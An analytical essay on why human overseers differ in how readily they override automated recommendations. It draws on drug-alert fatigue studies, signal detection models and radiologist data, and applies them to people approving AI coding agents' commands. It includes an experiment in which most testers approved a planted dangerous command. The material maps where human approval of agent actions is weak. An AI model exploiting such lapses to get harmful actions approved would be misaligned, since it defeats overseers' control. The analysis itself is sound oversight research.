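*Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) followed 993 doctors at a Seoul hospital from July 2016 to December 2017. The hospital had just introduced a record system that displayed warnings as coloured text under the prescription, so doctors could ignore them and keep typing. They overrode 62 per cent of 2.7 million alerts. Their override rate began to climb around month 12, and in the last six months it averaged 4.9 percentage points higher than in the first twelve.

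The rise varied between doctors, with a standard deviation of 8.3 points. For the middle half of them, it was between 1.5 and 9.3 points. The typical doctor received about 37 alerts a week, enough that chance alone would give the before-and-after difference a standard deviation of only about 2 points, so most of the spread was probably real.

The number of alerts a doctor received was one of the main predictors of the rise. Compared with the quarter of doctors who received the fewest, the other three quarters had rises 2.6, 2.9 and 3.3 points larger, from lower to higher alert volume. Surgeons had rises 1.7 points smaller than doctors in internal medicine. Doctors who prescribed more kinds of drug had rises 2.3 to 3.6 points smaller than those who prescribed the fewest. Cha and colleagues nevertheless suggest that doctors who prescribe many kinds of drug could be a target for prevention,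 which is hard to reconcile with that result. Fellows and trainees had larger rises than faculty, but only by 0.5 and 0.2 points.

The published margins of error on these predictions are about 0.03 points, which is far too small for 993 doctors. Treating each of the 2.7 million alerts as an independent observation would give about that margin. If the doctors were the unit of analysis, the margin for comparing one quarter of the doctors with another would be about 1.5 points. The effect of alert volume would probably still be detectable, but the differences between faculty, fellows and trainees would not.

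Fatigue also probably did not cause the whole rise. The increase appeared across the hospital, in every group of doctors and for many types of alert. If fatigue built up with each alert, doctors who received many should have reached the turning point earlier than doctors who received few. A common turning point better fits a shared cause, such as a change in the software's rules, which Cha and colleagues could not rule out. The number of alerts also rose after the first year. Nobody checked whether the additional overrides were appropriate.

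### How uneven exposure creates differences between overseers

Two doctors can start with the same training, software and threshold and still diverge because one receives more alerts. In Seoul, the middle half of doctors received 15 to 75 alerts a week. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* describes an emergency department where residents received 90 per cent of all alerts and overrode a larger share of their alerts than faculty did.

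In *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance*, Baysari, Zheng and colleagues (2020) separated the effect of exposure to alerts from other differences between doctors. They asked 127 university students to enter 60 prescriptions into hospital software, with alerts on 10, 50 or 80 per cent of them, depending on the student's group. All the students then entered the same 20 further prescriptions, with the same ten alerts. Students who had seen few alerts at first spent a median of 15.6 seconds on each alert, compared with 10.8 seconds in the middle group and 10.2 in the group that had seen the most. Recent exposure had changed how people handled identical alerts, though the difference between the middle and high groups was not statistically significant.

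The students were new to prescribing. The second part of the experiment followed directly after the first, so it is unclear how long the difference would last. Baysari and colleagues suggest that the students learned to hurry because nobody told them whether their responses were right. Hospital doctors rarely get such feedback either. Some of the doctors Newton and colleagues interviewed had become more careful after making a mistake or changing roles, but one said complacency returned after a while without another incident.

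The design of some alert systems widens the gap between physicians' habits of dismissing alerts. In the Singapore hospital, the catheter alert stopped appearing once a physician had answered it, but a dismissed alert came back every time the physician opened the patient's record. Suppose two physicians each dismiss their first alert. One answers the next alert and sees no more for that patient, while the other dismisses nine more. By Wang and colleagues' formula, with α at 0.05, the first physician's habit score is then just under 0.05 and the second's is 0.40. If both then move to a new ward and see the same patients there, the formula implies that the second is more likely to dismiss the first alert.

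Wang and colleagues estimated that differences between physicians accounted for 72 per cent of the variation in dismissals that the study's other measures did not explain. The figure for Boston's prescribers was 11 per cent. The two are not directly comparable, because the Singapore figure covers one kind of alert and comes from a type of model that tends to produce higher percentages. Exposure to alerts may matter in Boston too. The average prescriber in the Boston log overrode 45 per cent of alerts, but Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat* gives the rate for all alerts together as 52 per cent. If both are simple averages, prescribers who received more alerts must have tended to override a larger share of them.

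### When a rising override rate is correct

A doctor who overrides more warnings each month may be learning which ones are needless. Suppose the doctor dismisses a warning only when at least 90 per cent sure that it is wrong. A patient's first warning about a drug combination seems 75 per cent likely to be wrong, so the doctor heeds it, but a specialist decides to keep the patient on both drugs. If the combination were dangerous for this patient, it would have an 80 per cent chance of causing symptoms within a year. After a year without symptoms, the odds that the warning is wrong rise from 3:1 to 15:1, a probability of about 94 per cent. The doctor should now dismiss a repeat of the warning because the evidence has changed, even though the threshold is still 90 per cent.

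Repeats of this kind made up a large part of the alerts in New York, and Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that many overrides there may have been appropriate, so their count of repeats cannot distinguish fatigue from good judgement. A quick dismissal does not necessarily indicate fatigue either, since several of the junior doctors in Australia recognised familiar alerts at a glance and did not feel fatigued by them. In the student experiment, the groups that spent less time on each alert were no less accurate: 87 per cent of responses were correct in the group with the fewest early alerts, 91 per cent in the middle group and 86 per cent in the group with the most.

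A falling override rate can also mislead. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93 to 86 per cent after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. The rate could have fallen that far without any change in behaviour if the hospital had removed half of its alerts and pharmacists had always overridden the ones it removed. Of every 100 original alerts, 50 would remain, and pharmacists would override 43 of them, or 86 per cent.

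Showing that fatigue is harmful requires evidence about whether overrides were appropriate. Ancker and colleagues cite a review of patient charts in which experts judged whether doctors had been right to override drug interaction warnings. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time. This fits the overload account and is harder to explain as good judgement.

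### How AI advice changes the threshold

The main concern with drug alerts is that people override them too readily. AI advice can also lower the amount of evidence people require to decide a question, or make them more reluctant to correct the AI's answer. In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, recommendations lowered the evidence people required without significantly changing their accuracy.

On the c scale, the baseline threshold without AI was 1.16. Recommendations alone lowered it by 0.19, and recommendations with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. In both groups, the threshold also fell from the ten practice puzzles, which came with feedback, to the ten test puzzles, which did not. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation showed no such drop. They took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation.

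A lower threshold was not necessarily worse, although Benk and Miller describe this shift as a hidden bias. At a c of 0, a person misses real themes as often as they report false ones. Without AI, people's c was well above 0, so they missed real themes far more often than they reported false ones. Recommendations brought the two error rates closer together. Whether that helps depends on which error does more harm.

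People who knew more about this kind of puzzle were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their thresholds were no different. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible to the shift as novices. But their participants were members of the public, so "expert" here means someone good at word puzzles. They also report no comparison of how far recommendations moved the thresholds of more and less knowledgeable people, which they would need to show equal susceptibility.

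In a larger experiment, reported in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student exercise already graded 5 out of 10. The teachers could easily work out the fair grade from a list showing which of the five answers were correct. The fair grade was 8 for some teachers, which made the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it too lenient. The researchers randomly told each teacher that either a colleague or an AI had given the grade.

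| Suggested grade of 5 out of 10 | Average distance from the fair grade, colleague label | Average distance from the fair grade, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (fair grade 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When the grade was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they believed it came from an AI rather than a colleague. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22 per cent of the correction they made when the grade was labelled as a colleague's (14 per cent without adjustment). When the grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. The estimate for lenient grades is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades, but a combined analysis found that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient grades.

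The fair grade was easy to work out, so the AI label probably reduced teachers' willingness to correct harsh grades more than their ability to see that the grades were wrong. That is, the label raised their override threshold. Each teacher graded only one exercise, so the experiment compared randomly assigned groups and did not measure a change within one teacher. The effect was largest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, though some of these differences from other teachers are uncertain.

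Goulas and colleagues used questions teachers answered after grading to explain the deference, which they attribute mainly to teachers' belief that a harsh AI was competent. But the teachers also rated human graders as more able than the AI in both versions of the experiment, including the harsh one. That is hard to reconcile with the explanation, so the reason for the effect remains unclear.

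## Different thresholds and different skill

An overseer who overrides more often than a colleague may have a lower threshold or may be worse at telling faulty recommendations from sound ones. The override rate alone is not enough to determine which.

Suppose four engineers each review 1,000 proposals from an AI coding agent, of which 100 are faulty. Their company counts a needless block as a loss of 1 and a missed fault as a loss of 18. Ana is skilled and works to those costs. Ben is equally skilled but acts as though a missed fault costs 92. Carla works to the company's costs but is less skilled. Dan is less skilled than Ana and also worries more about missed faults. The signal detection model gives these results:

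| Engineer | Skill (d′) | Cost of a missed fault, as the engineer weighs it | Faulty proposals caught, of 100 | Sound proposals blocked, of 900 | Overrides in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 18 | 91 | 231 | 322 |
| Ben | 2 | 92 | 98 | 509 | 607 |
| Carla | 1 | 18 | 88 | 519 | 607 |
| Dan | 1.5 | 36 | 95 | 512 | 607 |

Ben, Carla and Dan each block 607 proposals, nearly twice as many as Ana. A manager who sees only the totals cannot tell that Ben differs from Ana in how he weighs errors, Carla differs in skill, and Dan differs in both.

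### Why the best cut-off depends on skill

An overseer's skill and threshold can vary independently, but the best threshold for an overseer depends on that overseer's skill. Lynn and Barrett (2014) note in *“Utilizing” Signal Detection Theory* that many users of the theory think of the two as independent.

Let x be the strength of the evidence against a proposal. Under the model's two bell curves, evidence of strength x is exp(d′x − d′²/2) times as likely to come from a faulty proposal as from a sound one. Multiplying that figure by the odds of a fault before the review, b/(1 − b), gives the odds after it. The overseer should override when those odds exceed the cost ratio:

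[b/(1 − b)] × exp(d′x − d′²/2) > C_f/C_m.

Solving for x gives the earlier formula for the best cut-off, k*. With r for the odds that a proposal is sound multiplied by the cost ratio, it becomes

k* = d′/2 + ln(r)/d′.

For the engineers, the odds that a proposal is sound are 9 to 1 and the cost ratio is 1/18, so r is 0.5.

| | Ana (d′ = 2) | Carla (d′ = 1) | Carla, using Ana's cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
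| Cut-off | 0.65 | −0.19 | 0.65 |
| False override rate | 26% | 58% | 26% |
| Catch rate | 91% | 88% | 64% |
| Total cost of errors | 391 | 728 | 887 |

Ana and Carla apply the same rule about probability. At these costs, an engineer should block any proposal with more than a 1 in 19 chance of being faulty, or about 5 per cent. One proposal in ten is faulty, so an engineer should block by default and allow a proposal only if the review lowers the chance of a fault below that threshold. Carla's reviews are less informative than Ana's, so fewer proposals fall below the threshold for her, and an engineer with no skill at all should block everything.

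If the manager tells everyone to use Ana's cut-off, this corrects Ben's threshold, and the total cost of his errors falls from 536 to 391. But the total cost of Carla's errors rises from 728 to 887, because she misses 36 faults instead of 12. Carla needs training that improves her skill. If it raised her d′ to 2, the total cost of her errors would be as low as Ana's.

Less skill can call for fewer overrides. When r is above 1, an overseer with no information should accept everything, so someone with very little skill should rarely override. r is 81 for the doctor who needs 90 per cent certainty to dismiss a drug warning, when one warning in ten is needless. If that doctor's d′ were 1 instead of 2, the best cut-off would rise from about 3.2 to about 4.9, and the doctor would catch almost no needless warnings. When skill is high, though, a small loss of skill can lower the best cut-off even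 with r above 1, before a larger loss raises it.

### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (2019, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2022), Chan, Gentzkow and Yu separated skill from threshold in real decisions. They studied chest X-rays from the emergency departments of the Veterans Health Administration, the public health system for US military veterans. Radiologists read the X-rays for signs of pneumonia, without any recommendation from an AI. The main analysis covers 4.7 million X-rays and 3,199 radiologists.

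Each X-ray usually went to whichever radiologist was on call, so radiologists at the same place and time should have received similar patients. Chan and colleagues checked this using 77 characteristics of the patients and their X-ray orders. These characteristics strongly predicted whether a patient would be diagnosed with pneumonia, but did little to predict whether the patient's radiologist tended to diagnose it often or rarely. Some small imbalances remained, so the researchers repeated their main analysis at the 44 of 104 sites where they detected no imbalance in patients' ages between radiologists.

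They counted a miss when a patient left without a pneumonia diagnosis and received one within the next ten days. A radiologist's miss rate is misses as a share of all their patients, not just those with pneumonia. After an adjustment for X-rays that had nothing to do with pneumonia, diagnosis rates ran from 8.9 per cent at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 12.3 per cent at the 90th. Miss rates ran from 0.2 to 1.8 per cent.

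Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases, with each additional percentage point in the diagnosis rate associated with an increase of 0.29 points in the miss rate. If they were equally skilled and differed only in their thresholds, those who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer cases, because each additional diagnosis would either catch a case or be a false positive. Similarly, Carla blocks far more proposals than Ana but still misses more faults (12 against 9).

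Sicker patients could also raise both the diagnosis rate and the miss rate, but differences in skill are the more likely cause. At the 44 sites with balanced ages, misses rose by 0.34 points for each additional point in the diagnosis rate, while the patients' recorded characteristics predicted a rise of only 0.02 points. Unrecorded differences between patients would have to be very large to explain the gap.

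To estimate how much skill matters, Chan and colleagues fitted a model in which each radiologist sees an imperfect signal of the patient's condition and chooses a cut-off for diagnosis. The signal's correlation with the true condition was 0.85 for the average radiologist, 0.76 at the 10th percentile of skill and 0.93 at the 90th. The average radiologist acted as though missing a case was 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. That ratio varied less, from 5.6 to 7.9. In the model, giving everyone the same skill reduced the variation in diagnosis rates by 39 per cent and the variation in miss rates by 78 per cent. Giving everyone the same ratio reduced the variation in diagnosis rates by 29 per cent and had no significant effect on miss rates.

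These percentages depend on the model's assumptions, including that signals follow a bell curve and that a radiologist's skill is unrelated to how they weigh different kinds of error. The conclusion that skill differs doesn't need those assumptions, because it follows from the finding that radiologists who diagnose more cases also tend to miss more.

### Simulated policies

Chan and colleagues then used the model to compare policies. They measured the harm from errors using the average radiologist's cost ratio, and expressed each policy's benefit as the percentage of that harm it would remove.

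| Policy | Missed cases per 100 cases of pneumonia | Unnecessary diagnoses per 100 cases of pneumonia | Harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 19 | 127 | 0% |
| One cut-off for everyone | 20 | 123 | −0.2% |
| Best cut-off for each radiologist's skill | 19 | 127 | 0.4% |
| Raise the least skilled quarter to the 25th percentile | 18 | 124 | 5.9% |
| Raise the less skilled half to the median | 15 | 117 | 14.4% |
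| Combine the judgements of two radiologists | 11 | 95 | 34.8% |

Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill*, a summary for general readers, says a fixed threshold leads to worse outcomes. The estimated loss is only 0.2 per cent, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so a fixed threshold might equally improve outcomes slightly. There is much stronger evidence that raising skill works better.

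The simulation leaves out the costs of training and of a second reader, so it doesn't show which policy is the best use of money. The result for two radiologists also assumes their errors are independent, and Chan and colleagues treat it as an upper bound.

Uniform cut-offs achieved little partly because the radiologists already agreed fairly well about how serious each kind of error was, and the simulated policymaker shared their average view. When the policymaker had very different priorities, a fixed threshold could help more than raising skill. A common standard would therefore help more where overseers disagree more among themselves or with their organisation.

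### What carries over to oversight

These effect sizes are specific to radiology, but the method could also be applied to overseers. Chan and colleagues list three conditions for using it: cases are assigned to decision-makers almost at random, decision-makers aim to match each decision to the true state of the case, and that state becomes known after at least one of the two possible decisions. They suggest that bail decisions may also meet these conditions.

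Review of an AI agent's actions can meet the third condition. If an engineer approves a harmful deletion, someone will probably notice the missing files, but if the engineer blocks a deletion, nobody may learn whether it would have done harm. Chan and colleagues faced the same problem, because doctors often can't tell whether a patient who received antibiotics had pneumonia.

A company that assigns proposals at random and traces later failures would therefore know each engineer's override rate and number of misses. An engineer who is clearly higher than another on both is less skilled. This test would identify Carla as less skilled than Ana. It would not identify Dan as less skilled than Ana, because he blocks more proposals but misses fewer faults (5 against 9), as a more cautious engineer of equal skill would.

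Oversight also differs from reading an X-ray unaided, because the recommendation is itself evidence. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) models a person who works with an automated detector, and concludes that the person should use one cut-off when the detector raises an alarm and another when it doesn't. A doctor might rightly need strong evidence to dismiss a warning but much weaker evidence to stop an order the software has passed. An overall override rate would combine both kinds of decision.

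### When a difference is an inconsistency

Once an organisation knows an overseer's skill and cut-off, it can work backwards to the costs that would make that cut-off the best one:

C_m/C_f = [(1 − b)/b] × exp(−d′ × (k − d′/2)).

For Ana and Carla the answer is 18, so they apply the same standard despite their different override rates. For Ben it is 92, so only his threshold is inconsistent with the company's, although his errors cost the company less than Carla's.

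*Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias* makes a similar comparison in monkeys. It measures how far each animal's bias was from the best bias for its level of skill, given the rewards and how often the target appeared.

The error weights implied by a person's threshold do not directly measure that person's values. Chan and colleagues point out that a radiologist with a mistaken belief about their own skill can behave just like one who weighs the errors differently. Lynn and colleagues suggest that attitudes to risk may also explain why people in the same experiment choose different thresholds.

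The calculation gives similar thresholds for the two groups of ear specialists in Yi and colleagues' experiment, even though the professors overrode the AI about twice as often as the senior residents. By the same rough estimate used earlier, the AI was wrong in 17 per cent of its disagreements with professors and only 10 per cent of its disagreements with senior residents. Allowing for this, the professors acted as though a missed fault was about 6 times as bad as a false override, and the senior residents about 5 times. If the professors had missed one more fault, their figure would have been about 5 as well. The numbers are far too small to show whether the two groups had the same standard or different ones.

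*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a related conclusion with a model of people taking advice from AI. A neutral attitude works best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate. A tendency to accept advice helps when the AI is more accurate, but can do harm when the person is more accurate. So an expert and a novice using the same system should not necessarily be equally willing to override it.

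Mohan, Rosengart and colleagues (2012), in *Sources of non-compliance with clinical practice guidelines in trauma triage*, asked 168 emergency physicians to manage 30 fictional injured patients, half of whom met official guidelines for transfer to a specialist trauma centre. The physicians varied in both skill and threshold. Male physicians had higher thresholds for transfer than female physicians, but no recorded characteristic predicted skill. The researchers used regression because, by their account, estimating one person's skill and threshold directly takes at least 100 cases.

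Even 100 cases give only a rough estimate of Ana's d′. If half of them are faulty, the 95 per cent margin of error is about ±0.6. If only one in ten is faulty, as in her real work, the margin is about ±1.1, which is too wide to distinguish her reliably from Carla.

Measured skill also depends on the standard for a correct answer. In the 2012 survey, a physician who delayed a transfer to order a scan had departed from the guidelines. Some of what the researchers measured as low skill may therefore have been disagreement with the guidelines about what to do first.

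A test can supply enough cases with known answers, but people may use a different threshold in a test than at work. *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making* (Mohan, Switzer and colleagues, 2026) compared emergency physicians' decisions in an online simulation with their hospital records. In the simulation, physicians transferred 84 per cent of severely injured patients and 37 per cent of those with minor injuries. In practice, the typical physician transferred 2 of the 9 severely injured patients they saw each year, and 15 of the 579 with minor injuries.

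Higher thresholds at work make sense, since severe injuries made up half of the simulation's trauma cases but less than 2 per cent of the injuries physicians saw in practice. That difference alone would not change which physicians had higher thresholds than others. Yet among the 38 physicians with records, thresholds in the simulation had no significant correlation with thresholds at work (0.22, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.12 to 0.51). Skill in the simulation did correlate with skill at work, at 0.46, among physicians who saw at least ten severely injured patients a year. The sample was small and the simulation simplified the work, so a better test might predict thresholds more reliably. With a test like this one, an organisation could identify some of its less skilled overseers but still be wrong about whose threshold is unusually high or low.

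## The argument that inconsistency undermines oversight

When the overseers of one system need very different amounts of evidence to override it, the organisation that relies on them may have less protection than its procedures suggest. The argument for this conclusion has four premises:

1. A control should protect to a known standard, whoever operates it.
2. Cases reach overseers for reasons that have little to do with risk.
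3. Overseers' thresholds differ widely even after allowing for skill, information and case mix.
4. Average figures do not show these differences.

If all four claims hold, whether an overseer stops a faulty recommendation sometimes depends on luck, and the organisation can't tell how often. The claim that thresholds differ widely has the least direct support, because few researchers have measured thresholds separately from skill.

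### Protection to a known standard

An organisation that relies on human approval needs to know roughly how many faults its reviewers will stop. Eric Brandwine, a security executive at Amazon, calls humans "not terribly consistent" in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. He says that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an adequate one, and soon a poor one.

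*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that people make decisions at defined points in an agent's work, calibrated to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action. A decision that depends mainly on who is on duty is not calibrated to any of these. The document also recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. If a company judged reliability by how few of an agent's proposals its engineers block, the same agent would look more reliable under a lenient engineer than under a strict one, and the company would give it more freedom because it had been checked less strictly.

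However, overseers can meet a known standard without all performing equally well. If a company needs its engineers to catch at least 80 per cent of faults, it hardly matters that one catches 82 per cent and another 97. On this view, differences above the minimum acceptable level are harmless.

But an engineer can reach any catch rate by blocking more proposals, so the company also needs a limit on false overrides. Together, the two limits can allow only a narrow range of cut-offs. An engineer with a d′ of 1.5 needs a cut-off no higher than 0.66 to catch at least 80 per cent of faults, and no lower than 0.52 to block at most 30 per cent of sound proposals. With a d′ of 2, the range widens to between 0.52 and 1.16. The objection therefore works much better for highly skilled overseers than for those who find faults hard to spot.

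### What mixed thresholds cost

Inconsistency can also lower the average catch rate. Suppose a company randomly assigns one coding agent's proposals to engineers who are equally skilled at reviewing them (d′ = 1.5). Half of the engineers are strict and block a proposal on little evidence (k = 0.2), while the lenient half require much more (k = 2.2).

| Engineers | Faulty proposals caught | Sound proposals blocked |
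|---|---|---|
| Strict half (k = 0.2) | 90% | 42% |
| Lenient half (k = 2.2) | 24% | 1% |
| Both halves together | 57% | 22% |
| Everyone at one threshold (k = 0.78) | 76% | 22% |

With one shared threshold, the engineers block just as many sound proposals but catch 76 per cent of the faults instead of 57. Alternatively, they could keep catching 57 per cent and cut their false overrides from 22 per cent to 9.

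The reason is the shape of the ROC curve. Each group of engineers operates at a point on the curve, and the average of the two groups is the midpoint of the straight line between those points. That line runs below the curve because the curve bows upwards. If both groups used the same threshold, their average would be on the curve.

If one proposal in ten is faulty, the strict engineers block some borderline proposals that have only a 5 per cent chance of being faulty, while the lenient engineers approve some that have a 49 per cent chance. The company gains if the strict engineers approve the first kind and the lenient engineers block the second.

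A gap of 2 between cut-offs is large, and smaller gaps reduce the catch rate much less. At around the same average false override rate, a gap of 1 lowers the catch rate by between 5 and 6 percentage points, and a gap of 0.4 by about 1. If thresholds explained the whole spread of override rates among Boston's prescribers, the loss under the same model would be roughly 4 to 6 points.

The calculation assumes that the engineers are equally skilled, see the same mix of cases and face the same consequences for errors. Without those assumptions, different thresholds may be right for different engineers. A shared threshold must also be set at a sensible level. If everyone used the lenient cut-off of 2.2, the company would be consistent but would catch only 24 per cent of its faults.

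### Who gets which case

Many cases reach overseers more or less by chance. In Chan and colleagues' study, X-rays went to whichever radiologist was on call. AI agents ask their users for approval, so the user is also the overseer, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out. A dangerous command therefore goes for approval to whoever started the agent, regardless of how careful they are.

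Differences in threshold become useful if an organisation sends its riskier cases to its stricter or more expert overseers instead of assigning cases at random. Suppose the company above can sort 1,000 proposals into 500 risky ones, of which 18 per cent are faulty, and 500 routine ones, of which 2 per cent are. If the strict engineers review the risky proposals and the lenient engineers review the rest, they catch 84 of the 100 faults and block 179 sound proposals. With one threshold for everyone, they would catch 76 faults and block 196 sound proposals.

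*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four serious incidents on Amazon's retail website in one week. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Amazon responded by adding senior engineer reviews for AI-assisted changes. Amazon maintained that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that it happened because an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

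Sorting works only if someone can recognise the risky cases in advance, and "AI-assisted" is a crude label for risk once AI writes much of a company's code. The senior reviewers must also be stricter or more skilled than the people they back up. The mixed results for senior doctors suggest that seniority does not guarantee strictness. But the argument from inconsistency is much weaker where an organisation has sorted its cases well.

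### Whether thresholds themselves differ

People who use coding agents report very different habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About 48 per cent said they read the requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skim them, and 21 per cent said they approve by default (some gave more than one answer). Twenty-three per cent would never let an agent delete files, but many others would sometimes allow it.

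An organisation would want some of this variation. In the same survey, 77 per cent said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 31 per cent said they are more careful at work than on personal projects. Respondents also worked on different projects with different agents. They were describing their own habits, which people tend to describe too favourably, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that more people have grown careless over time than the 34 per cent who admitted it.

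In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment on the common task of correcting AI-suggested labels, people with a more favourable view of AI left more of its errors uncorrected. This attitude could well raise someone's override threshold, but it could also lower their skill by making them check less carefully.

The main evidence against this argument comes from Chan and colleagues' radiologists, whose cost ratios differed only modestly (5.6 to 7.9). For overseers with a d′ of 1.5, that difference would put their best cut-offs about 0.23 apart, and mixing those cut-offs would lower the catch rate by less than half a percentage point. If overseers of AI resemble these radiologists, most of the visible inconsistency comes from differences in skill, and a common threshold would achieve little.

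People who approve an agent's actions probably differ more than radiologists do. Radiologists share years of training and a professional idea of what counts as a serious mistake. People who approve shell commands may never have discussed which ones to refuse. The premise is therefore plausible for AI agents, but confirming it would require a group of overseers who each judge many of the same faulty and sound proposals.

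### What averages conceal

In the company with strict and lenient engineers, one proposal in ten is faulty. The engineers block 25 per cent of all proposals, and would block 27 per cent if they shared a threshold. A manager who watches the overall override rate would see almost nothing wrong, even though the engineers let through 43 of every 100 faulty proposals and a shared threshold would stop 19 of those 43.

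The company's log would still show each engineer's rate, and a gap between 47 per cent for strict engineers and 4 per cent for lenient ones would be hard to overlook. Averages therefore hide the problem only from an organisation that doesn't check individual rates. But a manager who sees the gap still can't tell whether to correct the engineers' skill or their thresholds.

Average catch rates can also make engineers seem worse at spotting faults than they are. A manager who knew that the engineers caught 57 per cent of faults and blocked 22 per cent of sound proposals would calculate a d′ of about 0.96, although every engineer's actual d′ is 1.5. The manager might then pay for training in spotting faults when the engineers mainly need to agree on when to act. *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion* describes the same distortion within one person,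 whose measured sensitivity is too low if the threshold shifts between decisions.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), the AI company Anthropic published an experiment on how often people stop a dangerous action by a coding agent. Its agent, Claude Code, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved the command.

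Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused the command, with a sampling error of about 2 percentage points either way. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it used the experiment to support replacing human approval with an automated check. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, nevertheless found the result for human testers believable. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he accepts that constant requests for confirmation do not produce safe behaviour, but asks for independent confirmation of a separate claim about the product's resistance to malicious instructions hidden in what it reads.

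The testers were not working on their own code, so a mistake would have harmed them little. They might be more careful with files they needed. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so nobody can work out their skill or threshold from the published figures. If they refused 3 per cent of harmless commands, a 13.6 per cent catch rate implies a d′ of about 0.8, which means they were poor at recognising danger. If they refused only 0.3 per cent, it implies a d′ of about 1.65, which means they were fairly good at recognising danger but refused only when the evidence was overwhelming.

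Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session caught it about 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Alert fatigue in hospitals leads to more overrides, but here it would lead to fewer, because clicking through a prompt approves the action. The lower catch rate could reflect a rise of about 0.7 in the cut-off if skill (d′) stayed the same, or a fall of about 0.7 in d′ if the cut-off did.

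A fully attentive tester could have changed just as much, so fatigue is the obvious explanation but not the only one. After n harmless prompts, a tester might put the chance that the next one is harmful at 1 in n + 2, using a standard rule for estimating the probability of something that has not happened yet. The odds that a prompt is harmless would then rise from 11 to 1 after ten prompts to 51 to 1 after fifty. At a d′ of 1.5, this raises the best cut-off by about 1.0, which is more than is needed to explain the experiment's result. Anthropic also does not say that it timed the dangerous prompt at random, so testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest.

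Approval rates are also high in ordinary use. Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, and an earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives 93 per cent. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent submits before it starts work.

The gap between 3 and 39 per cent may partly reflect how much the user can see. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in commercial products show a bare command on a single line, while plans and previews of file changes are far more informative. Users may also reject a harmless plan because they would prefer a different approach. The gap therefore doesn't show that people apply a different threshold to commands.

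Both figures pool all users. In Anthropic's data, users differ most clearly in their settings. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and 25 per cent of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permissions. Some people therefore never see requests that others have to judge. The 97 per cent figure excludes those unseen requests because it covers only prompts that appeared.

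### What one test per person cannot show

A catch rate of 13.6 per cent could mean that every tester had the same 13.6 per cent chance of stopping a dangerous command, or that 13.6 per cent of testers always stop such commands and the rest never do. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the expected result is the same in both cases.

The consequences of a 13.6 per cent catch rate depend on how it is distributed among engineers. Suppose an agent proposes ten dangerous commands to the same engineer over a year. If every engineer has a 13.6 per cent chance of catching each command, there is a 77 per cent chance that this engineer stops at least one and discovers the problem. If instead 13.6 per cent of engineers catch every command and the rest catch none, the chance is still 13.6 per cent. In the second case, the company could also greatly improve its protection by finding the vigilant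 engineers and sending them the risky commands, which wouldn't help if all engineers were equally vigilant.

A second dangerous command for each tester would separate the two possibilities:

| Result of two tests | Everyone has a 13.6% chance | 13.6% always catch, the rest never do |
|---|---|---|
| Caught both | 1.8% of testers | 13.6% |
| Caught one | 23.5% | 0% |
| Caught neither | 74.7% | 86.4% |

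The truth probably lies between these extremes, and giving each person two tests would measure where. The share of people who catch both equals the square of the average catch rate plus the variance between people. The square of the average is 0.018, so if 5 per cent of the testers caught both, the variance would be about 0.032, a standard deviation of 18 percentage points.

Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, prove that with *t* tests per person, the results reveal only the first *t* moments of the distribution of individual rates. The first moment is the average, and the second adds the variance. Their example is a large set of coins, each flipped twice. If a quarter land heads both times, a quarter tails both times and half one of each, then almost all the coins must be fair, because a mixture of biased coins would produce more matching pairs. More tests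 per person show the distribution in more detail, even when there are too few to measure any one person well.

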